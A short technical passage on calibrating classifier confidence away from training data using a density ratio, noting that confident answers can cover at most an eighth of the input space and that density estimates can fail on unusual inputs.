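This approach also limits the share of the input space that can get confident answers. Confidence of 90% requires $r(x) \ge 8$. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is uniform over pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the requirement becomes $p_{\text{in}}(x) \ge 8$. A density must integrate to 1, so it can be that high on at most an eighth of the space. Language models have a similar limit on how many strings can be probable, but an ordinary classifier has no limit on how many inputs can get confident answers.

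According to Kristiadi and colleagues, Meinke and Hein (2020) used density estimation to obtain uniform confidence far from the data without a Bayesian network. This guarantee is useful only to the extent that the estimated density is accurate near real images. Hein and colleagues cite evidence that generative models can assign high density to inputs unlike their training data. Where that happens, $r(x)$ is large and the formula leaves the original classifier's confidence almost unchanged.
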